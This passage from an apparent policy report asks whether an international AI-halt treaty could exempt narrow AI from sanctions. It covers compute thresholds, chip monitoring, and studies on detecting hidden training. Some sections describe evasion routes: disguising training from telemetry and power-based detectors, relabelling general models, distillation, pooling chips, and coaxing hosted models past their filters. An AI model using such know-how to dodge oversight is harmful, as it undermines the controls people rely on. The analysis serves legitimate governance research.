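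Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters must go into facilities that governments declare and inspectors monitor, although the owners keep the chips and can use them remotely. MIRI chose the number to fit the training thresholds. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. A hospital with two eight-chip servers would be just within the limit, but a weather service that wanted 32 H100s to train a model like GraphCast would need a monitored site.

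The limit also covers memory: an unmonitored cluster may have no more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This closes the gap that Nvidia's H20 exposed in the American rules. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would let a buyer keep about 107 H20s unmonitored, but the memory limit allows only 13.

The third set of limits applies to research, because better algorithms would let developers build stronger models within the same thresholds. The draft restricts work on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training spread across many unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. MIRI calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but considers it necessary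 here.

Application-specific research "is permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general abilities. MIRI's examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The ban on designing better AI chips has no such exception, so narrow AI would have to run on hardware that was no longer improving.

### Who may approve an exemption

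Narrow models that need a lot of computation depend on a paragraph in the article on training that lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exemption can either allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision or create a presumption that runs in the middle band will be approved. The United States and China can each veto an exemption.

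A model that forecasts floods or detects wheat disease would have to qualify under "other activities", since the draft's exemptions don't mention weather or farming. The draft also doesn't define narrow AI. Because the exemption for "medical technology" is based on purpose, a company could claim it for a general model. But inspectors would see the code and the training data, so a developer would find it hard to convince them that a model trained on trillions of words from the web was built to read X-rays.

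The paragraph includes no deadline for a decision, no criteria and no right of appeal. The exemption also might not last, because the Director-General can change the training thresholds immediately if he or she sees a security risk, and the change stands for thirty days before the council has to approve it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, required two-thirds of a 15-country council to vote for an exemption. If its agency did not answer a request for a mid-sized training run within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, although the agency could extend the period as often as it liked. In the later text, the United States and China can grant an exemption quickly if they agree, but either can block it permanently. A Brazilian laboratory would have reason to prefer the older council, where neither country could stop its project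 alone.

The older version was much stricter about research, however. It restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that made AI more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It did not protect application-specific work. Adding that protection is probably the most important change for narrow AI between the two texts. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, kept the protection and did not change the thresholds.

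### The thresholds tested on real systems

Developers don't always publish the FLOP they used, but it is often possible to estimate the figure. One way is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, which gives an upper limit. The other works for models that read sequences of tokens, the short pieces into which developers cut text. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and the calculation that corrects the parameters costs about twice as much again. This gives roughly

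training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model that processes DNA with each letter as a token. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so its training used about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Those cores could do at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. Training AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, took about 20 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, or at most 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The company EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs new proteins.

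Carmakers publish less about training compute. Tesla stated around 2021 that its driver-assistance software consisted of 48 neural networks that together took 70,000 chip-hours to train. If the chips were A100s, the total was at most about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or an average of under 2 × 10²¹ per network.

The table compares these systems with an ordinary X-ray classifier and three general language models with published weights, and shows how the draft would treat a new training run of the same size as each. The figure for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, comes from MIRI. It is consistent with OpenAI's count of 2.1 million H100-hours, which would be 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took about a tenth as much compute.

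| System | Range | Training FLOP | New run of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 classifier, 100,000 chest X-rays | Narrow | About 3 × 10¹⁶ | Free |
| AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | At most 7.5 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Tesla's 48 driving networks | Narrow | At most 8 × 10²² in total | Free if separate runs |
| AlphaFold 3 | Narrow | At most 1.4 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| gpt-oss-20b | General | About 5 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
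| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | General | About 8 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | Narrow | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempted |
| Evo 2, largest version | Narrow | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempted |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | About 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempted |

The agreement would not affect most narrow AI. The X-ray classifier took less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation at which monitoring starts, and a wheat-disease detector would probably need a similar amount. The thresholds are a problem for large scientific models, which are narrow in subject but learn from enormous datasets, as language models do. Two of them exceed the threshold for the ban, while gpt-oss-20b, which can hold a conversation, write programs and work through mathematics problems, falls below it.

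Officials could correct both mistakes. The technical body could exempt a successor to ESM3 unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption, and inspectors could refuse a new gpt-oss-20b if its training methods were not on the whitelist. MIRI would have preferred to set limits by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI therefore uses computation as a proxy and leaves officials to correct the errors. This is reasonable where officials have access to the site. Because the design relies on those corrections, the number 10²⁴ alone would be a poor test of which products are narrow enough to sell abroad.

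The draft sets its thresholds per training run, so Tesla's 48 small networks would not need approval, but a single network that did the same work would. Carmakers, including Tesla, have been moving towards single networks. MIRI lists self-driving vehicles among the possible exemptions, so they would probably be allowed, but a firm making warehouse robots might have to seek approval.

A large narrow model can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data because it worried that someone might use the model to design such viruses. An inspector looking for signs of general intelligence would have no reason to object if another developer added those genomes back to the training data.

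### Models that already exist

The draft doesn't ban models trained before it takes effect, however large they are. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 and judged that, since many had published weights, nobody could stop people from using them. The draft instead limits changes to older models by counting any further training as "post-training", which is capped at 10²³ FLOP and requires approval above 10²² FLOP as usual.

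These ceilings leave a lot of room for specialised products. A company that adapted Llama 2 70B to radiology with a billion tokens of medical reports would use about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 4 percent of the amount that requires approval. It would reach the ban only if it fine-tuned on about 240 billion tokens, an eighth of the number Meta used to train the model. The FLOP limits are the same for any use, so the research restrictions would have to stop a company from fine-tuning the same model to design better training methods.

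The draft agreement would also leave inference unrestricted in principle. In large monitored facilities, inspectors would only need to confirm that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. MIRI suggests connecting the chips with slow cables, because training needs chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Nobody would check chips outside those facilities. One H100 has enough memory to run gpt-oss-120b, so a clinic with a single server could legally use a general assistant to summarise patient notes or write training code.

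MIRI accepted this leniency towards existing models because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much just by being run. It warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. By late 2026, models were doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. The leniency therefore looks considerably riskier than when MIRI wrote the text, and an exemption for all older models would carry the same risk.

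### How other proposals define permitted AI

An older treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), starts from the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but also prohibits deploying, transferring, possessing or using any system above it. Scientists who had downloaded Evo 2 would have to delete it. The compute limits have no exemption for narrow AI, and developers escape regulation only below 10²¹ FLOP, so even AlphaFold 2 would probably need safeguards such as risk assessments or outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI of any size, and Miotti defines human-level AI as AI not "constrained to a narrow or specific domain of expertise". Narrow systems therefore fall outside that clause but are still prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP.

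Counting computation is simple, so two governments would rarely disagree about what this text prohibits. The drawback is that it bans a protein model and a chatbot on identical terms. The text also commits its members to working towards distributing the benefits of safe AI "globally", without limiting that to members, which is a more generous promise to outsiders than MIRI makes.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a milder treaty than the draft agreement, one that would put development above a compute threshold under strict oversight. The developer of a large protein model would then face the same process as the developer of a large chatbot, but the result could differ.

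ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* takes another approach. It calls for a 20-year pause on the most powerful systems and would bar any AI from improving other AIs. When a critic objected that this condition was too onerous, the reply was that it applies only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code themselves. Nearly all modern AI is "found", because training is a form of optimisation. An AI that reads X-rays would still meet the condition because it improves no other AI, but a model trained to search for better designs of large AI models would not. The condition would be useful in a sanctions exemption because it excludes this second kind of model, which a simple exemption for narrow AI would allow. It is less useful for judging a general assistant, which improves other AIs only if someone asks it to.

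*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised March 2025) permits the most. Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high capability, broad generality and the ability to act autonomously. In the section *Engineering the future*, he uses "Tool AI" for any system that lacks at least one of the three. A self-driving car acts on its own but qualifies because it is narrow, so the term covers more than systems that answer on request.

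Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* sets correspondingly loose limits. It caps the total computation behind a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which the model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s. The first cap is a thousand times MIRI's threshold, so every system in the table would be legal. Below the caps, developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, while developers who could show that their system was narrow, weak or passive would face ordinary liability.

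Aguirre's liability-based approach works better for domestic regulation than for export controls. Liability affects companies that a court can reach, but the harm from an export would occur in a foreign laboratory. More importantly, his definition of Tool AI includes a very capable general model that only answers questions, which could greatly help a sanctioned country's AI engineers. A coalition that used this definition for exports would also need to require that the tools be narrow.

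Keep the Future Human includes a rule that would improve MIRI's text. It adds the computation that produced a model's training data to that model's total. If another model produced the data, that model's own total is added too, unless a person significantly changed the data. The total for a small model distilled from a large one therefore includes the large one's total. MIRI's text counts only the run that adjusts the parameters. Its inspectors could notice machine-written data in a run above 10²² FLOP, but a smaller distillation would go unreported.

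### Countries that stay outside

Every exemption described so far applies inside the coalition, where inspectors can see what a developer is doing. Under MIRI's draft agreement, only parties may own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Parties must by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties, with no exception for hospitals.

The rule on ordinary chips is even broader. The draft defines any chip made with a 28-nanometre or newer process as "advanced", which includes the processors in current phones and laptops. Members may not sell these to non-parties either, unless the technical body authorises it. MIRI presumably intends the body to authorise most such sales, but the text does not set a default. Read literally, the draft would let a country outside the agreement buy the X-ray software freely but require the coalition's permission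 for the computer needed to run it.

No article restricts the sale of a finished model unless the sale assists prohibited research. The draft also does not stop a hospital in a non-party state from sending its X-rays to a server in a member state, since inspectors would already be monitoring that server. MIRI mentions that members could go further if necessary and ban non-parties from renting chips or using hosted models.

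Sanctions could take all this away. Before resorting to sabotage or force against a state that seems to be building superintelligence, members are supposed to try trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. The draft does not define the scope of these measures and has no exemption for medicine or AI. It does require members to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but that wording suits military action better than trade restrictions. A lawyer could argue that it covers both, but a bank would be unlikely to rely on it when deciding whether to process a hospital's payment.

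Training a narrow model could put a non-party in danger, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If a university in a non-party state trained its own version of Evo 2, a DNA model, the state's government could face sanctions or worse. The university could avoid this only with an exemption from the technical body, and the draft gives non-parties no procedure for requesting one. Inviting the inspectors in might work, but the country would then be accepting much of what membership involves.

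### Access as a reason to join

MIRI argues that countries outside the agreement should join it. In a later post on non-parties, it proposes rewarding members with access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and helping poorer members by providing technical assistance and covering part of their costs. Non-members would lose their supply of chips and could not offer AI services in members' markets. Their position would worsen each year as their existing chips wore out.

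The argument against exempting narrow AI from sanctions on non-members is that it would weaken the incentive to join. Members have to accept foreign inspectors, restrict their researchers and give up any frontier project. A country that could get the coalition's best medical and agricultural models without joining would enjoy the main benefits of AI while others accepted those restrictions. MIRI points out that each country that stays out also makes things harder for members, because they have to spend money monitoring that country and their own companies may be tempted to move research there. If even one outsider built superintelligence, the agreement would have failed. On this view, patients who go without an X-ray reader for a few years suffer a real but much smaller harm, which their government can end at any time by signing.

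The case for the exemption begins with patients in the sanctioned country, who did not choose their government's policy. An AI tool that reads X-rays contributes nothing to superintelligence, so withholding it reduces the danger only if the hardship changes the government's mind. A government willing to defy both the United States and China over a frontier project seems unlikely to give it up for better tuberculosis screening. Banning harmless products also gives the government a grievance to publicize and its companies a reason to build replacements. Engineers who learn to design medical models and the chips to run them gain skills that a frontier project could use. A country that no longer depends on the coalition for useful AI has less to lose by defying it.

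The exemption matters most for countries with a modest AI industry and a strong dislike of foreign inspectors. Free access to the useful models might persuade a few of them to stay out of the agreement. A small country with no AI industry would probably join with or without the exemption, because it gives up little and gains computing power that it could not otherwise get. A large country with a frontier laboratory gives up so much by joining that access to narrow AI hardly affects its decision.

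Nuclear technology is a partial comparison, and MIRI modelled parts of its text on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, yet all three belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has helped Pakistan treat cancer with radiation. For decades the main supplier countries refused to sell most reactors and fuel to the three. They made an exception for India in 2008, which critics said rewarded a country for staying out. None of the three has joined since, but all had security reasons for wanting a bomb that cheaper medicine could not have outweighed. This suggests that sharing medical uses with non-members would lose a treaty few members, while sharing the industrial technology is a more serious concession.

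The same division is possible for AI because the reward MIRI proposes for joining is mainly chips and supervised computing. A coalition could exempt finished narrow models and hosted services so that outsiders can use them, and reserve chips, large training runs, and help with both for members. A hospital in a non-party country could then use AI to read X-rays, but the country's universities could not train the next protein model without the coalition's hardware, so its government would still have a substantial reason to join. Hosting the models would preserve more of that reason than selling copies, since the coalition could end the service if the country began a frontier project. But hospitals would be wary of depending on a service that could be withdrawn, so the coalition would have to promise in advance not to cut off medical services as punishment, which would give up some of its leverage.

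## How well a narrow-AI exemption could be policed

A coalition that exempted narrow AI from its sanctions would have to tell narrow products from general ones, usually without inspectors in the buyer's country. It could check a model's training compute, training data, outputs and test results, how the customer accesses the model, and what the customer's chips are doing. Nobody seems to have combined these checks to police an exemption, but regulators and researchers have tried most of them separately, with uneven results.

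### Training compute and output type

The European Union already separates general models from narrow ones, though for a different purpose. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, and whether a model qualifies depends on its "significant generality". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines leave this phrase undefined. They do give weather modelling as an example of a task too specific to count.

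Officials needed something they could measure, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* offers an indicative test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet the test and for models that don't. It based the compute threshold on eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

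For sanctions, the EU test's condition on output is more useful than its compute threshold. The draft halt agreement's compute limits would ban new training runs as large as those for the protein model ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2, but would allow one as large as that for the chatbot gpt-oss-20b. The EU test classifies all three correctly, because all of them exceed 10²³ FLOP but only gpt-oss-20b writes text.

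Anyone with a copy of a product can see what it produces, but the developer holds the records of its training compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reports that the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might be. For more than a third of these models, then, outsiders could not tell whether training compute exceeded that threshold. A coalition could address this by requiring vendors to hand over their training records before they use the exemption.

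The EU test works less well for narrow products that write prose, such as a radiology program that drafts reports. It also misses small chatbots trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

### Training data and the Kimi experiment

A developer can also try to narrow a general model by choosing its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026, and measured the result.

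Moonshot noticed that its models were getting better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) attributes this to security material scattered through the company's general training data and to security exercises among its later training tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested two versions of the model in-house, giving each three attempts to take control of software with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel.

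The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained on everything solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the version without the security material, which Moonshot released, solved 81 percent. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but the released model is still very good at these tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Further training therefore added about 57 points, and removing the security material took back about a sixth of that gain.

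This is a single experiment on one ability, and a company willing to lose more of its model's programming skill could presumably have filtered more heavily. Still, a vendor's statement that it filtered the training data would be weak evidence that a general model had lost an ability. Training data is much better evidence of what a model can't do when all of the data is narrow. A model trained only on X-rays and diagnoses has had nothing to learn programming from, and an inspector with access to the developer's files could confirm that fairly quickly.

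### Capability tests

Enforcers can test a finished model without knowing how its developer made it. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a test of Kimi K3 by American and British government institutes. The institutes had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The institutes also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

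Outsiders can therefore measure a strong ability and compare models. The results would be a less reliable basis for export licences, because they describe the model on the day of the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training (further training after the main run). About three months of it raised the score on Moonshot's test from 33.3 to 90.5 percent. If a buyer receives the parameters, a test result is only a lower limit on what the model could do after more training. If a customer uses the model on the vendor's server, the result holds until the vendor changes the model.

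A vendor seeking an export licence has a reason to make its model look weak, and testers can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. This hardly matters for an X-ray classifier, because it accepts only images and returns only a number.

### Weights, hosted services and devices

A customer can get a narrow AI product as a file of parameters, as access to the vendor's server, or inside a device such as an X-ray machine. A bank or customs officer can establish the form of delivery more easily than any other fact about the sale, and that form determines what happens after a mistake.

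*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove this to its rivals. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Containing a model after its release would therefore mean monitoring buyers of only a few chips.

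Barnett puts the parameters of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which suggests file size as a crude check that takes almost no effort. DenseNet-121, a common design for X-ray classifiers, has about 8 million parameters and takes up some 30 megabytes. A vendor who says a product contains only such a classifier, but ships a file thousands of times as large, would need to explain the difference. Small general models of a few gigabytes would be harder to catch this way.

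The provider of a hosted service sees every request and can limit or end the service, but it can't see who is using the customer's account. A device with the model built in is easy to count at the border, but a capable laboratory could probably copy the model out of it. That would be worth the effort only if the vendor had installed a general model.

### Whether chips are training or running models

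Training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. Three studies from 2026 tried to tell the two apart without reading anybody's data.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Over five rounds, they disguised training as other work and then retrained their detector to catch it. The detector identified training correctly in 98.2 percent of cases overall, but in only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest disguised ones. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. The readings pass through software that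 the chip's owner controls, so an inspector could not trust them without tamper-resistant hardware.

An inspector may be able to identify what kind of computing a chip is doing by clamping a probe around its power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200, making 930 five-second recordings with 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. When they disguised the training in four ways, an improved detector caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of them. The fourth involved light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model. The detector caught 48 to 88 percent of those cases, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule. The method needs physical access to the chip, and probably an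 inspector on site.

A meter on a building's power supply would be less intrusive. During training, many chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre's power use and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, so the paper also tested a method that accumulates evidence over time, which raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The best disguise found hid training from this second test for a whole day in 13 percent of cases, but in a small trial it increased the computation needed for training by 93 percent.

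These are good results for a young field, but the last study used no measurements from a real multi-chip site. Kimpson and his colleagues also warn that some legitimate work, such as running a model over a large batch of files, can have the same regular cycle as training.

The bigger gap for an exemption is that all three methods distinguish training from inference but do not identify the model. They cannot be used to distinguish a hospital running an X-ray reader from one running a general assistant, because both are doing inference. They would also flag a hospital training its own small model just as they would flag an AI laboratory.

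Inspectors would need another method to identify what the chips were used for. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty proposal, Scher (2025) describes one in which the owner declares what the chips computed and the inspector repeats a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results match. Scher calls this research early-stage. The method would also need the sanctioned country's cooperation.

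### Relabelling, fine-tuning, distillation and pooling

The simplest way around an exemption is to sell a general model under a narrow label. A vendor could put a chatbot's parameters inside a program that shows the user only X-ray results. If the customer receives the program, the customer's engineers can remove the display and use the model directly. If the vendor hosts the program, the engineers can only send requests to it, but this barrier is imperfect. MIRI notes that it is fairly easy to write inputs that make today's leading models produce output their developers try to prevent.

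Fine-tuning is less of a problem for products that really are narrow. An X-ray classifier has not been trained on text, so a laboratory would save nothing by building an assistant from it. But if a product is built on a general model, the buyer can fine-tune it back towards general use or towards more harmful uses.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies a model becomes a new provider, with duties of its own, if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Adapting Llama 2 70B to radiology with a billion tokens of reports would take less than 0.2 percent of that threshold. The rule is designed to decide who is responsible for a model, and it would be far too loose as a limit on what a buyer can do with one.

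Developers can use distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's outputs, to get around a compute limit that counts only a model's own training run. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *Keep the Future Human* proposes adding the larger model's compute to the total, which would close this loophole in the rules, but an inspector would still have to find out that a larger model was used.

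Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was comparatively poor at hacking, presumably because Anthropic's filters kept hacking material out of Fable's answers. If so, a provider's filters limit what others can learn from its service, though Moonshot's own further training made up the difference within months.

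A laboratory can also pool chips that officials approved in separate small orders. Ten hospitals with 16 H100s each have 160 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 72 days at full speed, though training across separate buildings would take much longer. Counting the chips used for each job would not reveal the pooling, as Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because a state is in effect one customer that can split a large job into pieces that look innocent. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, allowing only smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. For exports, the most practical step is probably to limit total sales to the country as well as sales to each buyer.

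### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so any fixed limit allows stronger models each year. If efficiency triples each year, it rises 27-fold in three years. A training run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, nearly seven times MIRI's figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. To keep the limit equally strict, officials would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. A new model trained with as much computation as AlphaFold 3, which took up to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, would then exceed the limit.

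Barnett gives estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year, so threefold is at the low end. The newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a personal best guess of about 10 times, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10, with a range of 2 to 400, but calls its own method quite unreliable. Barnett's highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability halves every two months. This catch-up rate is the relevant measure for a laboratory trying to reproduce a model that somebody else already has.

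| Gain per year | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Time until a run of 10²² FLOP matches one of 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because the draft agreement lets anyone train below 10²² FLOP without telling an inspector.

Limits may hold up better than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer language model designs at different sizes. In very small runs, all the improvements it tested made training about 8 times as efficient. When extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the gain from the transformer design alone was 352-fold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm the largest advances. If the gains depend on large runs, an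 agreement that bans such runs should slow algorithmic progress.

But the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of AI progress may also come from better training data, which a lab can prepare without a large cluster. A ban also wouldn't slow a country that ignores it. If an exemption relies on a compute limit, the limit probably needs updating every year.

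### A sample general licence

The following text is an illustration. No government has proposed it.

An illustrative general licence for narrow AI would let anyone supply a customer in the sanctioned country with an AI product that does one of the following: reads medical images, forecasts weather or floods, detects crop or animal disease, predicts the structure of molecules, or translates. If the customer receives the model itself, its training must have taken no more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP if it can generate text, computer code, images or video. The total would include any model it was built from and any model that produced its training data. If the supplier keeps the model and returns only results, the training limits would not apply, but the supplier would have to refuse requests outside the listed task and keep usage records for two years. A cloud provider could rent each customer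 up to 10,000 H100-hours a year, or the equivalent, to train or run a product that meets the task and training limits. The licence would not cover AI chips, products that help to develop AI models, or models that design new proteins, genes or organisms. Suppliers would have to report any replacement of the model inside a product. If they knew or had reason to know of a use outside the licence, they would have to stop supply and report the use within ten days. The licence would expire after twelve months, but updates to products already supplied would be permitted for two more years.

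The lower limit in paragraph 2 comes from the EU and the higher one from MIRI's draft. Paragraph 4 counts chip-hours because cloud companies already bill by them. Paragraph 7 lets officials reset the numbers each year without leaving hospitals with software that nobody is allowed to repair.

### Six transactions

A vendor might want to send a hospital an update to the program that reads its chest X-rays. The licence covers the update if the model is still a small classifier, because its training is far below the limit. If the vendor has switched to a fine-tuned general model, the general model's training counts towards the limit and the hospital can use the new version only on the vendor's server. The vendor knows which model it used, and a coalition regulator could check the file size and the training records. Wrongly refusing the update leaves known faults in a program that doctors rely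 on, while wrongly allowing it permanently puts a general model on the hospital's computer.

If a university asks for the weights of a protein structure predictor the size of AlphaFold 3, the licence covers the transfer. It does not cover the largest version of ESM3, which was trained with slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP and designs new proteins. The developer's publications usually show how much compute a model used and what it does, and any biologist can see whether it predicts structures or invents sequences. A transfer approved by mistake could not be reversed, while a wrong refusal would delay the university by some months as it applied for a specific licence. The danger from a mistaken transfer would be the misuse of biology and would have little to do with superintelligence, which is why paragraph 5 excludes design models of every size.

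A weather service retraining a forecasting model like GraphCast in the cloud would need under 6,000 H100-hours at full speed, which fits within the yearly allowance of 10,000. The cloud company could get the hours from its billing records. It could also trust the chips' built-in readings, because it owns the chips and the customer does not control the system that reports them. The readings would not show whether the customer was training a weather model or fine-tuning a general-purpose one, and the allowance is enough to repeat the radiology adaptation of Llama 2 about 90 times. But a customer that broke the rules could not train a very large model, because reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 28 years of its allowance.

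A company offers schools a hosted general chatbot. The licence doesn't cover it, because answering pupils' questions on any subject is not one of the listed tasks. This is the easiest of the six cases to decide, since the provider knows what it is selling. A correct refusal also does the most harm here, because every pupil goes without a useful tool. If the coalition allowed the service, engineers could borrow the schools' accounts for help with their code or to collect answers for distillation. Mass collection would show up in the usage records, but a developer can get useful results from a few thousand well-chosen answers.

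A translation company wants to supply an open-weight general model that it has fine-tuned for translation. If it started from gpt-oss-20b, the total is about five times the limit for models that write text, so the company may not send the file. It may offer the same model as a hosted translation service under paragraph 3. A technician can usually identify the original model by comparing the file with published ones, because fine-tuning leaves most of the structure intact. Wrongly allowing or refusing the transfer would do little harm, because the customer can download the original and fine-tune it itself. A refusal mainly deprives the customer of paid support.

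Suppose a hospital orders 32 H100s. Paragraph 5 excludes chips, so the seller must apply for a specific licence. Officials should ask what the chips are for, since a single H100 can read thousands of X-rays an hour. All 32 would need about a year at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP of training, so the models they could run are more worrying than the models they could train. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each. The model would fit in the 2,560 gigabytes of memory on 32 H100s, but not on 16, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

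Only an inspector on site could check such a sale properly. Scher estimates that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so the whole order would hardly show on a hospital's power bill. Officials could require a power meter and yearly visits as a condition of the licence. A hospital that is wrongly refused can use hosted services if its connection is good enough, but a wrongly approved sale gives a laboratory a small but useful cluster that will last for years.

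### Whether the leaks would matter

Sceptics of any exemption can point to most of the evidence above. Labels are easy to change, tests give only a lower limit on a model's abilities, and the studies on detecting training assume that an inspector can reach the building. Barnett's ranking of failures also supports the sceptics. He considers a breakdown in hardware monitoring reversible but the release of a dangerous model almost irreversible, and he recommends caution because nobody will know when the point of no return is near.

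The serious leaks from a narrow-AI exemption would involve chips, large amounts of cloud time and unpublished general models. The sample licence excludes chips, caps cloud time and keeps those models on the supplier's servers, although smuggling would continue regardless. Leaks of narrow tools matter less. A frontier laboratory would gain nothing from obtaining an X-ray reader under false pretences, and it would gain less from coaxing general answers out of a translation service than from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. This argument holds only while the best downloadable models are not dangerous enough to need containing. If they became so, the coalition would have to restrict the small clusters that can run them, including those in hospitals.

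### Whether narrow tools are still worth exempting

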